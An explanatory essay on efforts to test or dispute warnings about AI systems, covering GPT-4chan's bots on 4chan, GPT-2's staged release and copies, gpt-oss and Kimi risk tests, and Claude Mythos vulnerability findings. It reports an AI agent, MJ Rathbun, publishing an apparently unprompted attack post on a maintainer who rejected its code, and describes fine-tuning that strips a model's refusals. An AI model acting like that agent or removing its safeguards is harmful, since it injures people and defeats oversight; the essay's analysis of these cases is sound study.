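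Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted on the same board as if they were people. Sources differ on the numbers. According to The Next Web, one bot ran for 48 hours, and nine others joined it for the second 24. Together they posted more than 15,000 replies, over a tenth of all posts on the board that day. Kilcher then improved the bots and ran them for another day, which brought the total to more than 30,000 posts. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that the 30,000 were posted over two days, while Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) attributes the 15,000 to nine bots. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* gives only 1,500 posts for the 24 hours, probably a typo for 15,000.

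On June 3 Kilcher published a video about the project and put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He also released code for running the model on a server, but not the code for the bots. In the documentation he warned users not to deploy the model without strict limits on scope, impact and duration. He had contacted Hugging Face beforehand, when the site had no way to restrict who could download a model. Within days it rushed out such a feature and limited access to GPT-4chan, and it soon blocked access completely. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and posted copies elsewhere, according to The Gradient (2022).

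Andrey Kurenkov reports in The Gradient that Kilcher first planned a paper on whether the board's users would take the GPT-4chan bots for people. Kilcher described the result as "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He did not build it to refute anyone, and it became an argument about danger only when researchers objected and he replied that he had heard vague talk of harm but "absolutely zero instances of actual harm".

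### Kilcher's demand for a victim

Kilcher also asked his critics to name a likely harm that people could not already do with GPT-J or an even simpler program. This argument about marginal risk was his better one. The board was vile before he arrived, the training data was already public, and 4chan eventually blocked his bots, so the added harm to its regular readers was probably small. Kurenkov answered that anyone who wanted to harass a particular group would now have less work, because Kilcher had already done the training. Kilcher conceded that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant.

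The demand for an actual victim was much weaker. Kilcher made it three days after publishing the weights, when nobody could know what 1,400 strangers would do with them. The board's readers were anonymous, so nobody could follow up with them. The critic Jonathan Mannhart compared him to a polluter who asks to see the lung cancer his smoke has caused.

Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, thought that asking for evidence of past harm missed the point because the harm was foreseeable. Keyes gave the example of spending a grandmother's estate on gas station cards and throwing them over a prison wall, which people could call stupid before the first fire. This is close to the legal idea of recklessness. But the argument depends on the harm being foreseeable, which Kilcher also disputed. He said that the model was hard to aim at anyone and would usually "misbehave in odd ways".

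Users of the board argued over whether the posts came from a bot, a team or a government agent, and they kept accusing each other of being bots after the bots had gone. Kilcher said that people there "were not impacted beyond wondering" about the strange account, but he was pleased that "Seychelles", the country whose flag appeared on its posts, had become slang on the board. None of this amounts to serious harm. But one man with ten bots had written a tenth of a busy forum's posts for a day, and many readers took them for human. This supported critics' warnings that language models would make it easy to flood a forum.

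On June 21 Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated an open letter condemning the deployment, and more than 200 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The signatories admitted that their field had no shared norms for releasing such models, but thought it essential to condemn "clearly irresponsible practices" anyway. Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, also opposed the unrestricted deployment, but he objected to the letter because it singled out one independent researcher. This seemed to him like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", and he thought there were more civil ways to act. Tran had a point, since it is somewhat unfair to make an example of one person for breaking norms that nobody has written down.

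### Is posting online an experiment on people?

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who directed medical imaging research at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, made the most specific objection, that Kilcher had performed experiments on humans "without informing users, without consent or oversight". In a mock application to an ethics board, Oakden-Rayner proposed to have a bot post 30,000 discriminatory comments, "to see what happens", on a forum with many underage users and members of the groups under attack. Medicine has strict rules about such experiments, Oakden-Rayner argued, because researchers have a history of harming people, usually from groups with little power.

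Kilcher replied that he was a YouTuber, not an academic. He was right that a university ethics board had no authority over him, but that made no difference to people reading the posts. He also wanted some of a researcher's standing. He had planned a paper, he offered researchers his records of how users responded to the bots, and he said he had released the model so that others could reproduce his results.

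His defenders argued more persuasively that 4chan was already full of bots and that people there wrote the same sort of thing themselves. Strangers post offensive comments all the time, and nobody expects them to get their readers' consent. If Kilcher had typed a few such posts by hand, he would have been an ordinary troll. His project was an experiment because he disguised programs as people and recorded how readers responded, originally intending to publish the results. It also operated on a larger scale, since one person could not type 15,000 posts in a day.

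Oakden-Rayner was right that it was an experiment on people, but perhaps too sure that no board would ever have approved anything like it. Boards sometimes allow researchers to deceive people if the risk is small and the researchers explain the deception afterwards, as Kilcher did in his video. But a board would have asked about the teenagers on the forum beforehand. It might also have suggested recruiting adults for a private forum and telling them that some of the posters would be bots, which would still have shown fairly well whether people could spot them.

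### An agent that argued back

In February 2026, a different sort of experiment affected Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. An AI agent with an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to the code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that he closed the request because the project requires a human who understands each change. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words that attacked his character and, according to Willison (2026), accused him of prejudice.

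The person running the agent came forward anonymously some days later and called the project "a kind of social experiment". The aim was to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, so the operator was not trying to refute any warning. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh quotes the operator as saying that they did not order the attack or read it before it was published. The agent's personality file, written in plain English, described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" when it was right and not to be an asshole.

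Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person wrote it. His best evidence for the first possibility is the account's activity log, which he describes on The Shamblog. It shows 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack coming eight hours in. That makes it very likely that an agent was running, but the operator could still have sent it an instruction at any time.

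### Consent, control and who looked for harm

The children in the Tesla videos had at least a parent's permission. Parents may agree to a risky operation for a child because the child stands to benefit, but Park's children had nothing to gain if Tesla's reputation improved. Park said it was a "little tough" to persuade his wife, and that she agreed once he promised to drive. Qazi wrote that she was on board "as we explained how safe it will be". The test was supposed to find out whether it was safe, so she agreed partly because she had been told the answer in advance.

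Nobody asked 4chan's readers for their consent. Shambaugh had even stronger grounds to object, because his project had a published rule against what the operator was doing. The people running the project had in effect already refused to take part, whether or not the operator had read the rule.

Deploying a system to disprove warnings about it raises the question of consent for many more people. Loveday argued that at least 100,000 drivers were already testing Tesla's software on public roads, with no known injuries. Unlike the drivers, the pedestrians around them had not chosen to take part, and most probably did not know which cars were running the software.

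Control over the tests varied just as much. Park could stop his test within a few yards. Kilcher switched off his bots, but he could not recall the weights from the people who had downloaded them. MJ Rathbun's operator could have shut down the agent at any moment but was hardly watching it, and sent it messages of five to ten words such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it to "act more professional" and then left it running for six days.

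As a precaution, the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between AI models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The switching did nothing to protect Shambaugh, and it made the companies less likely to notice a problem. Park's foot near the brake, by contrast, protected the person in danger.

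Anyone watching the Tesla videos could see whether the car hit the child. Kilcher kept records of how users responded to his bots, but these could not show what readers later thought or did. He left it to his critics to look for harm. Oakden-Rayner, who did so, received a wave of transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned.

In the case of MJ Rathbun, the victim, Shambaugh, found the harm himself. He told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he did not consider the post libelous and had not been bothered by it. He was more worried about readers who might believe it, and about what the same tools could do to other people. About a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh also said he had been lucky, because he understood at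 once that he was probably dealing with a program and had no reason to fear an angry stranger. A less technical victim might have been frightened and kept quiet, and the operator could then have reported that nothing went wrong in the experiment.

Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator apologized to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him, and has since deleted the agent's virtual machine. The deletion probably also destroyed any records on the machine that could have shown who started the attack. Shambaugh still does not know who the operator is. He thinks he would need to subpoena GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, and then an email provider to have a chance of finding out.

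## Releasing or rebuilding a model that was held back

MJ Rathbun's operator could end that experiment by deleting a virtual machine, but that doesn't work once a model's weights are published, because strangers then have copies. People in AI first argued at length about publishing weights over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could continue for several paragraphs, and after a few tries the result often looked as though a person had written it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold that version, along with the training code and data, and publish only one with about 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use large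 models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation and spam.

OpenAI's warning was fairly modest. The company gave no probability or time span, and it called its decision to withhold the model "an experiment" that it was not sure was right. It expected that other researchers would be able to reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. Much of the press coverage was about research "too dangerous to release", a stronger claim that is easier to ridicule.

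In May OpenAI adopted a staged release for GPT-2. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps left time to study each version before deciding on the next. Four outside institutions also studied the models. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size. A center on extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI gave the small difference in credibility between the August version and the full model as one reason for publishing the latter, and added that it had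 seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### Was OpenAI right to wait?

Many academics who worked on language thought OpenAI was after publicity. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, disagreed with them about GPT-2's importance but tried to make a good case for releasing it. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he first estimated what a copy would cost. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so a copy would need 80. That would have cost about $50,000 at the time, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error.

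A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay that, while a small research group probably could not. Withholding the model might therefore stop mainly the people who would have built defenses. But Howard thought a delay of a couple of months was useful, because computer security researchers also warn the people affected by a flaw before publishing the details. He concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

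In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued that the best defense against a deceptive technology is to let everybody see what it can do. Zhang distinguished deceptive technologies, such as photo editing, from destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a faked picture. Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date.

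Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He was less worried about individual lies than about floods of short comments that would make an opinion look popular. Zhang's remedy works less well here, because readers who know that such comments exist still can't tell which ones are fake. But Zelikman expected somebody to publish a copy within months, and he admitted that the governments and companies with most to gain could build their own. His best argument was that developers would sooner or later have to decide whether to withhold something much more dangerous, and that it was better to practice on GPT-2, whose release would do limited damage.

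The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticized how it did so. The EFF objected that hinting at dangers without backing them up carries its own risks. This is a reasonable complaint about any withheld model, because outsiders cannot check the danger claim without access and must trust a company that benefits if people think its model is powerful.

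### Two master's students and a copy

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a copy of the full model in August 2019, soon after OpenAI had released the version half its size. They had no earlier experience with language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. The figure matches Howard's estimate from February.

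OpenAI had described how it chose its training data, though it had not published the data. The students used the same method, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They removed Wikipedia, because standard tests draw on it, and dropped near-duplicates and very short documents. They adapted the training code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers had also held back their largest version. On most tests the copy predicted text about as well as the original.

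They published the model partly because OpenAI's strategy depended on it being hard to reproduce, and they had shown that it wasn't, so many other people could do the same. They also thought that such models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text, and called the release "a reasonable first step" against future abuse. They were arguing that keeping GPT-2 secret would not protect anybody, not that it was harmless.

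The copy is good evidence on that point, though it counts less against OpenAI than it may seem to. OpenAI had claimed only that withholding the model would buy time, and it bought about six months. By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and none of them had published a full-size model. The model had stayed out of public hands partly because it was expensive, but also because several people who had a copy chose not to share it, and any one group could have ended that by publishing.

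Withholding of this kind cannot last long, because computing gets cheaper and methods improve. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, notes that by then anyone could train a model of that class for around $20, about 2,500 times less than the students' estimate.

The students did not need to publish the weights to prove their point about cost. Building the copy had already shown that two beginners could do it, and they could have reported the method, the bill and the test scores. By publishing the weights, they exposed other people to whatever danger GPT-2 posed and learned nothing more about whether withholding works. Outsiders could reasonably have objected to taking the students' word for the scores, but a few trusted researchers could have checked the model in private. Something similar had happened two months earlier.

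### Connor Leahy changes his mind

On June 6, 2019, Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it on July 1. He had used free computing from Google, about 200 hours of his own time and several hundred euros. He explained his reasons at length and asked anyone who disagreed to try to change his mind. One reason, similar to Zhang's, was that a public model would push people to deal with online misinformation.

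Three people from OpenAI, including its policy director Jack Clark, talked to Leahy for an hour about possible dangers and how much the company had discussed the decision internally. He came away reassured about OpenAI but still planned to publish. He changed his mind after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

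The argument that persuaded Leahy was mostly about future research, not GPT-2. Someday a researcher will build something truly dangerous, and the field will need to already have a habit of letting people hold such things back. If the first developers to delay a release for safety are met with ridicule and a rival copy, later ones will be less likely to delay. Leahy concluded that researchers should respect each other's safety concerns even when those concerns turn out to be wrong. On June 13 he announced that he would not publish his model, though he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

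The weakness of this argument is that it applies equally to sincere and self-serving warnings. Delaying GPT-2 by a few months did little harm to other researchers. If a company could keep a valuable model to itself indefinitely just by calling it dangerous, deferring to its warning would do much more harm, and companies would have more incentive to exaggerate. Leahy's norm probably needs a limit, such as the fixed release date that Zhang wanted or a check by outsiders.

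His copy also turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives results from a proper evaluation, done with OpenAI's help. It measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model scored 109.47. His model also did far worse on two other tests, and he doubted that it could write even as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which was already public. He attributed the gap to differences in his training setup. The better figures he had published a week earlier were unreliable because he had made beginner's mistakes in the evaluation, such as letting his training and test data mix, and he said he had acted rashly.

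It is easier to give up publishing a model that doesn't work, but Leahy thought the flaws were easy to fix and that even the weak model could save someone else some of the computing needed for a strong one. He also said, correctly, that its quality did not affect his main argument.

If he had published it on July 1 and no harm had followed, people would have cited this as evidence that the full GPT-2 was safe, even though his model resembled GPT-2 in size but not in ability. The release would also have seemed to prove that a student could reproduce GPT-2 in his spare time, which he had not yet done. Asking for objections first took a week and prevented both mistakes.

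By 2021 Leahy was a leading member of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build and publish a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. The group argued that a public model would be good for society on balance because it would allow more safety research. EleutherAI's models included GPT-J, which Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned on 4chan posts.

### Working out the marginal risk

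Much of the GPT-2 dispute was about marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds, though few people used the term. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) measures this risk against both closed models and existing technology, and proposes six steps for assessing it. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defenses, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defenses could meet it, and states the uncertainties. The paper applies these steps to seven published studies of misuse and finds six of them incomplete.

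For GPT-2, for example, "misuse" is too vague to count as a threat. Zelikman describes a more specific one, in which somebody floods a forum with fake comments to make an opinion look popular. Who does it also matters. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish curious amateurs, people with enough programming skill to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as governments.

The risk was already substantial in 2019, when companies and governments paid people to post comments under false names or posted the same text thousands of times. Writing by hand is slow, and identical text is easy to spot. A language model removes both problems, which is where any added risk would come from.

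Existing defenses included spam filters, limits on new accounts and readers' own suspicion. OpenAI built a program that recognized about 95% of the full model's output. On a forum with 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by GPT-2, the program would catch 95 of the 100. But if it also wrongly flagged 5% of the human posts, that would add another 495, so about five in six flagged posts would be by people. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

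The evidence of added risk depends heavily on what was already public. In February 2019 no model of this quality was public, and the risk added by releasing one was uncertain and possibly considerable. By November the 774-million-parameter version had been public for three months, and the full model's text was only 0.19 points more credible on the ten-point scale. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy was also public, so OpenAI's final release added very little risk.

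A developer may cite other people's likely releases as a reason to publish first, and that first release then lowers the marginal risk of everyone else's. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that their work was "not unique", and OpenAI said in May that other groups' ability to build similar models had influenced what it released. Each of these judgments was sensible enough on its own, but together they can produce the large total risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about.

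The best argument for publishing was that it could help people develop new defenses. OpenAI said it was releasing the full model partly to help people detect the model's output, and it published a detector. It admitted that attackers could use the detector to learn how to avoid it, and that fine-tuning a model made its text harder to recognize. Publication therefore helped both defenders and attackers, and it is hard to say which gained more.

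The main uncertainty was about the well-funded groups. OpenAI could watch public forums where amateurs discussed spam, but it could not see what an intelligence agency did in private. By November, releasing the full GPT-2 probably added little risk. In February, when nobody had done the studies, it was reasonable to wait for them.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and covers only known kinds of misuse. It therefore does not address Kaplan and Garrick's category for unforeseen scenarios. Its results also go out of date. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk from faked sexual images of real people. By late 2026 at least one developer of open models was worried enough about hacking to weaken its own product.

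### No brake and no record

A marginal risk assessment is a forecast, and if it is wrong, the mistake is unusually hard to correct once the model's weights are public. The developer can take down the official download page, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can keep sharing copies.

The model people use may not be the one the developer tested. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI gave one of its open models additional training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it remained about as capable as before. Someone with enough skill and computing power could therefore remove most refusals from a model whose weights have been published.

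The developer also doesn't learn what people ask the model to do, whether they run it on their own machines or on rented ones. Companies that host open models for others could help with monitoring, but a careful criminal would avoid them. Kapoor and colleagues note that the same privacy benefits hospitals and banks, which can use a model without sending confidential data to anyone. A developer can't give them this privacy without also giving it to criminals.

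Ethics aside, this makes publishing weights a poor way to test a claim that a model is dangerous. In a good test, the person running it can record what happens and stop if things go badly, but someone who publishes weights can do neither. The danger can also grow after the release, because people keep inventing better ways to fine-tune a model and better tools to connect it to.

### Closed models leak too

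Defenders of open weights reply that restricting access to the weights is less safe than it looks. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as an online service, planning to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. In 2023 Meta restricted its language model LLaMA to approved users, and copies soon spread outside that group.

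A closed model's safeguards can also fail without a leak. Users trick models into answering forbidden questions, and some companies sell fine-tuning services that customers can use to weaken a model's refusals. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. The risks of an open release should be compared with those of a closed model, including its leaks and broken safeguards.

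They are right about this, and it lowers the marginal risk of open weights, but it does not make releasing weights equivalent to hosting a model. When users find a trick that works on a hosted model, the company can fix the model, ban the users or shut the service down. A leak takes away those options, which is why it is a disaster for a company that withheld a model for safety. The possibility of a leak is a reason to improve security, or to doubt how long the weights will stay private, but hardly a reason to release them.

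### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025, after delaying the release in July to run more tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," in a post that Gizmodo reproduced. Aidan Clark, who led the research, also wrote that the model "can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder.

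OpenAI had several reasons for publishing gpt-oss, but disproving a warning was not one of them. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), the company wrote that its mission was to "put AI in the hands of as many people as possible". It also wanted other countries to build on American models instead of those of authoritarian states. Earlier that year, in a remark quoted by Willison, Altman said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open weights, but added that not all his colleagues agreed.

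In 2019 OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 first and watched what people did with them. With gpt-oss, it tried to find the worst case before anyone outside had the weights. Wallace and colleagues acted as an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. After training the model to stop refusing requests, they trained it on biology questions with access to a web browser. Because it was worst at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had another model insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. They also trained a version on hacking competitions.

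In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3, one of the company's closed models, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, also tested it and found it about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for "high" risk, and it decided to publish gpt-oss partly because of these results.

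Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. That would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is a mistake on the side of caution. But the tests measured knowledge and problem-solving on paper, and they used the methods of 2025, while later attackers will have better methods to use on the same weights.

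The study was still a much better response to a claim of danger than simply releasing the model would have been. Like O'Dowd's mannequin, it gave the feared failure a fair chance to occur where it could hurt nobody. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that three independent groups of experts reviewed the method and that OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. On the same day, OpenAI announced a $500,000 competition for finding new safety problems in gpt-oss. The competition was a good idea, but the timing was odd because OpenAI could no longer fix problems in the copies people had already downloaded.

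Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a popular safeguard. OpenAI partly did this for gpt-oss by roughly halving some of the biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount and found no clear difference in biological skill. Removing half of the material on a subject may be too little, since the model can still learn the subject from the other half.

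### Trimming the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a similar approach to hacking risks in 2026. In July it had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,800 times as many as the full GPT-2. In October it announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights, to limit misuse. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that this came amid growing fear that AI able to act on its own could greatly increase hacking.

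So Moonshot was acting on a warning, not trying to disprove one. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) considers the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until it released the weights. Withheld models often have this problem, but here it lasted less than two weeks, as Moonshot released the weights on November 4, the date it had promised.

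Removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, had scored 33%. Whether K3.1 Pro counts as a cautious release depends on whether it is compared with the untrimmed version, which was better at hacking, or with K3, which was far worse. The removal eliminated about a sixth of the untrimmed version's 57.5-point gain over K3.

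It is also unclear how long even that sixth will last. Security researchers and criminals both have collections of the kind of material Moonshot removed, and either group can now try to train the missing skill back into the model. Moonshot probably won't find out unless someone publishes the result or uses it in an attack that investigators trace.

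## Challenging a warning without releasing anything

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen responded to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 by publishing a copy of the model. When another company held back a model in April 2026, most people who doubted its reasons published only test results.

The company was Anthropic. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as Anthropic's most capable so far. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from general release and gave access to a group of technology companies, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first.

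Anthropic's warning covered two abilities, finding flaws and building exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, gives exploit building as a main reason for the limited release.

Most doubters could not try Mythos themselves. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* points out that over 99% of the flaws were also still secret, because software makers had not repaired them yet. So several security companies checked whether other models could also find the handful of repaired flaws that Anthropic had described in public.

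### Eight models and two old flaws

AISLE, a Prague start-up that uses AI to find and repair software flaws, published its test within two days. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, reports results for two of Anthropic's examples, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, both free operating systems.

AISLE gave the models only the function that contained each flaw, plus some context, rather than a whole operating system to search. It asked in a single message whether the code had security problems, and for OpenBSD it also hinted at which behavior to consider. The models had no tools and could not run code.

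All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025 after attacking its own work. It has about 20 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion at a time. DeepSeek's R1, one of the larger models, has 671 billion. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, explained it fully. Moonshot's Kimi K2 explained part of it, and one model called the code "robust".

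After AISLE published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort called this a very fair test and ran each version of the code three times on six models. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code but wrongly reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only gpt-oss-120b was right every time.

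False alarms are as much of a problem here as they were for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. At AISLE's overall false-alarm rate, a search through 1,000 sound functions and one flawed one would find the flaw but also raise about 670 false alarms. Repaired code probably looks more suspicious than most code, so the real number would be lower, but someone would still have to check every report.

### From sixty lines to a whole operating system

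The function with the FreeBSD flaw is about 60 lines long, while FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 7.5 million lines in 35,000 files. Someone who gives a model the right 60 lines has already done most of the searching. One commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw.

To find the flaw by searching the whole kernel, a model or the people running it must choose where to look and rule out a lot of code that only looks dangerous. Building an exploit is a separate task, in which the attacker must get past the system's defenses and make the attack work reliably, and some real flaws don't allow that.

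*Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test by Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked each model eight times to find it. No run produced a fully correct answer for either flaw, although OpenAI's GPT-5.4 twice picked out the right function in the FreeBSD file. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the flawed function. Three then identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs. But on the OpenBSD function, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was fully correct in only one of eight runs, and Google's Gemini missed the flaw every time.

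Vidoc, which also sells security software, chose the file for its models too, but used a more elaborate procedure in which one model divided the file into chunks and a separate agent examined each chunk and could look up other parts of the code. Both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, each in three runs out of three. Only Opus found the OpenBSD flaw, also in all three runs. Both models only partly identified two other flaws.

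Semgrep and Vidoc used the same two models on the same FreeBSD file, so the procedure probably explains most of the difference between their results. This supports Fort's main argument, that the system around a model matters more than the model. It also weakens Semgrep's result as a defense of Anthropic. Older models failed when Semgrep simply asked them to find the flaw, but anyone who wanted a better procedure could have built one.

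Neither company made a model find the file in the whole operating system. Fort's *System Over Model* came closer with a simple scanner that gives every file to a cheap model, then has the model review its own reports several times. When given the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, five of six models caught the flaw in at least two of three runs. False alarms on the repaired version fell to one in 18.

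AISLE then ran the scanner over the whole kernel. Hundreds of reports passed the model's own review. AISLE checked the 30 or 40 top-ranked reports with help from coding assistants, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one new bug. The computing cost under $100 in total. Fort reports no such success with the older OpenBSD flaw, and expects the scanner to miss many of the more complicated flaws that AISLE's full system has found. Even so, this was a real search, which answers much of the complaint about the first test.

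### How far ahead Mythos was

None of these companies tried to build a working attack. AISLE asked its models how one might work and graded the answers. Fort accepted that Mythos might be ahead at this stage.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access to Mythos. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which took over the same network in six of ten attempts and a second network in three of ten,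 according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Cheng and colleagues report results on two new sets of known, repaired flaws. Mythos used 21 of the 41 flaws in the first set to take full control of the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. No other model did this under the same conditions. On the second set, of 898 flaws, Mythos succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Anthropic ran its own models in these tests, which is not ideal, but university researchers led the work on both sets and checked Anthropic's results on the first.

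The best overall account is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review that the research group Epoch AI published in June 2026. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, into a single index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some doubters had rated the two models as equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests of an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5.

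Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a leap in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had promised Project Glasswing up to $100 million in model credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool whose code programmers have checked unusually thoroughly, got five reports from a Mythos scan. Only one was a real security flaw, and it was minor. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

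Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was probably better at finding flaws because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. The small models in AISLE's first test were weak at this. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives some support to Epoch AI's conclusion, reporting that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of Mythos's reports and confirmed 90.8% of them. Another 21,119 reports had no review outside Anthropic, and a smaller share of those may be correct if the firms did not get a typical sample.

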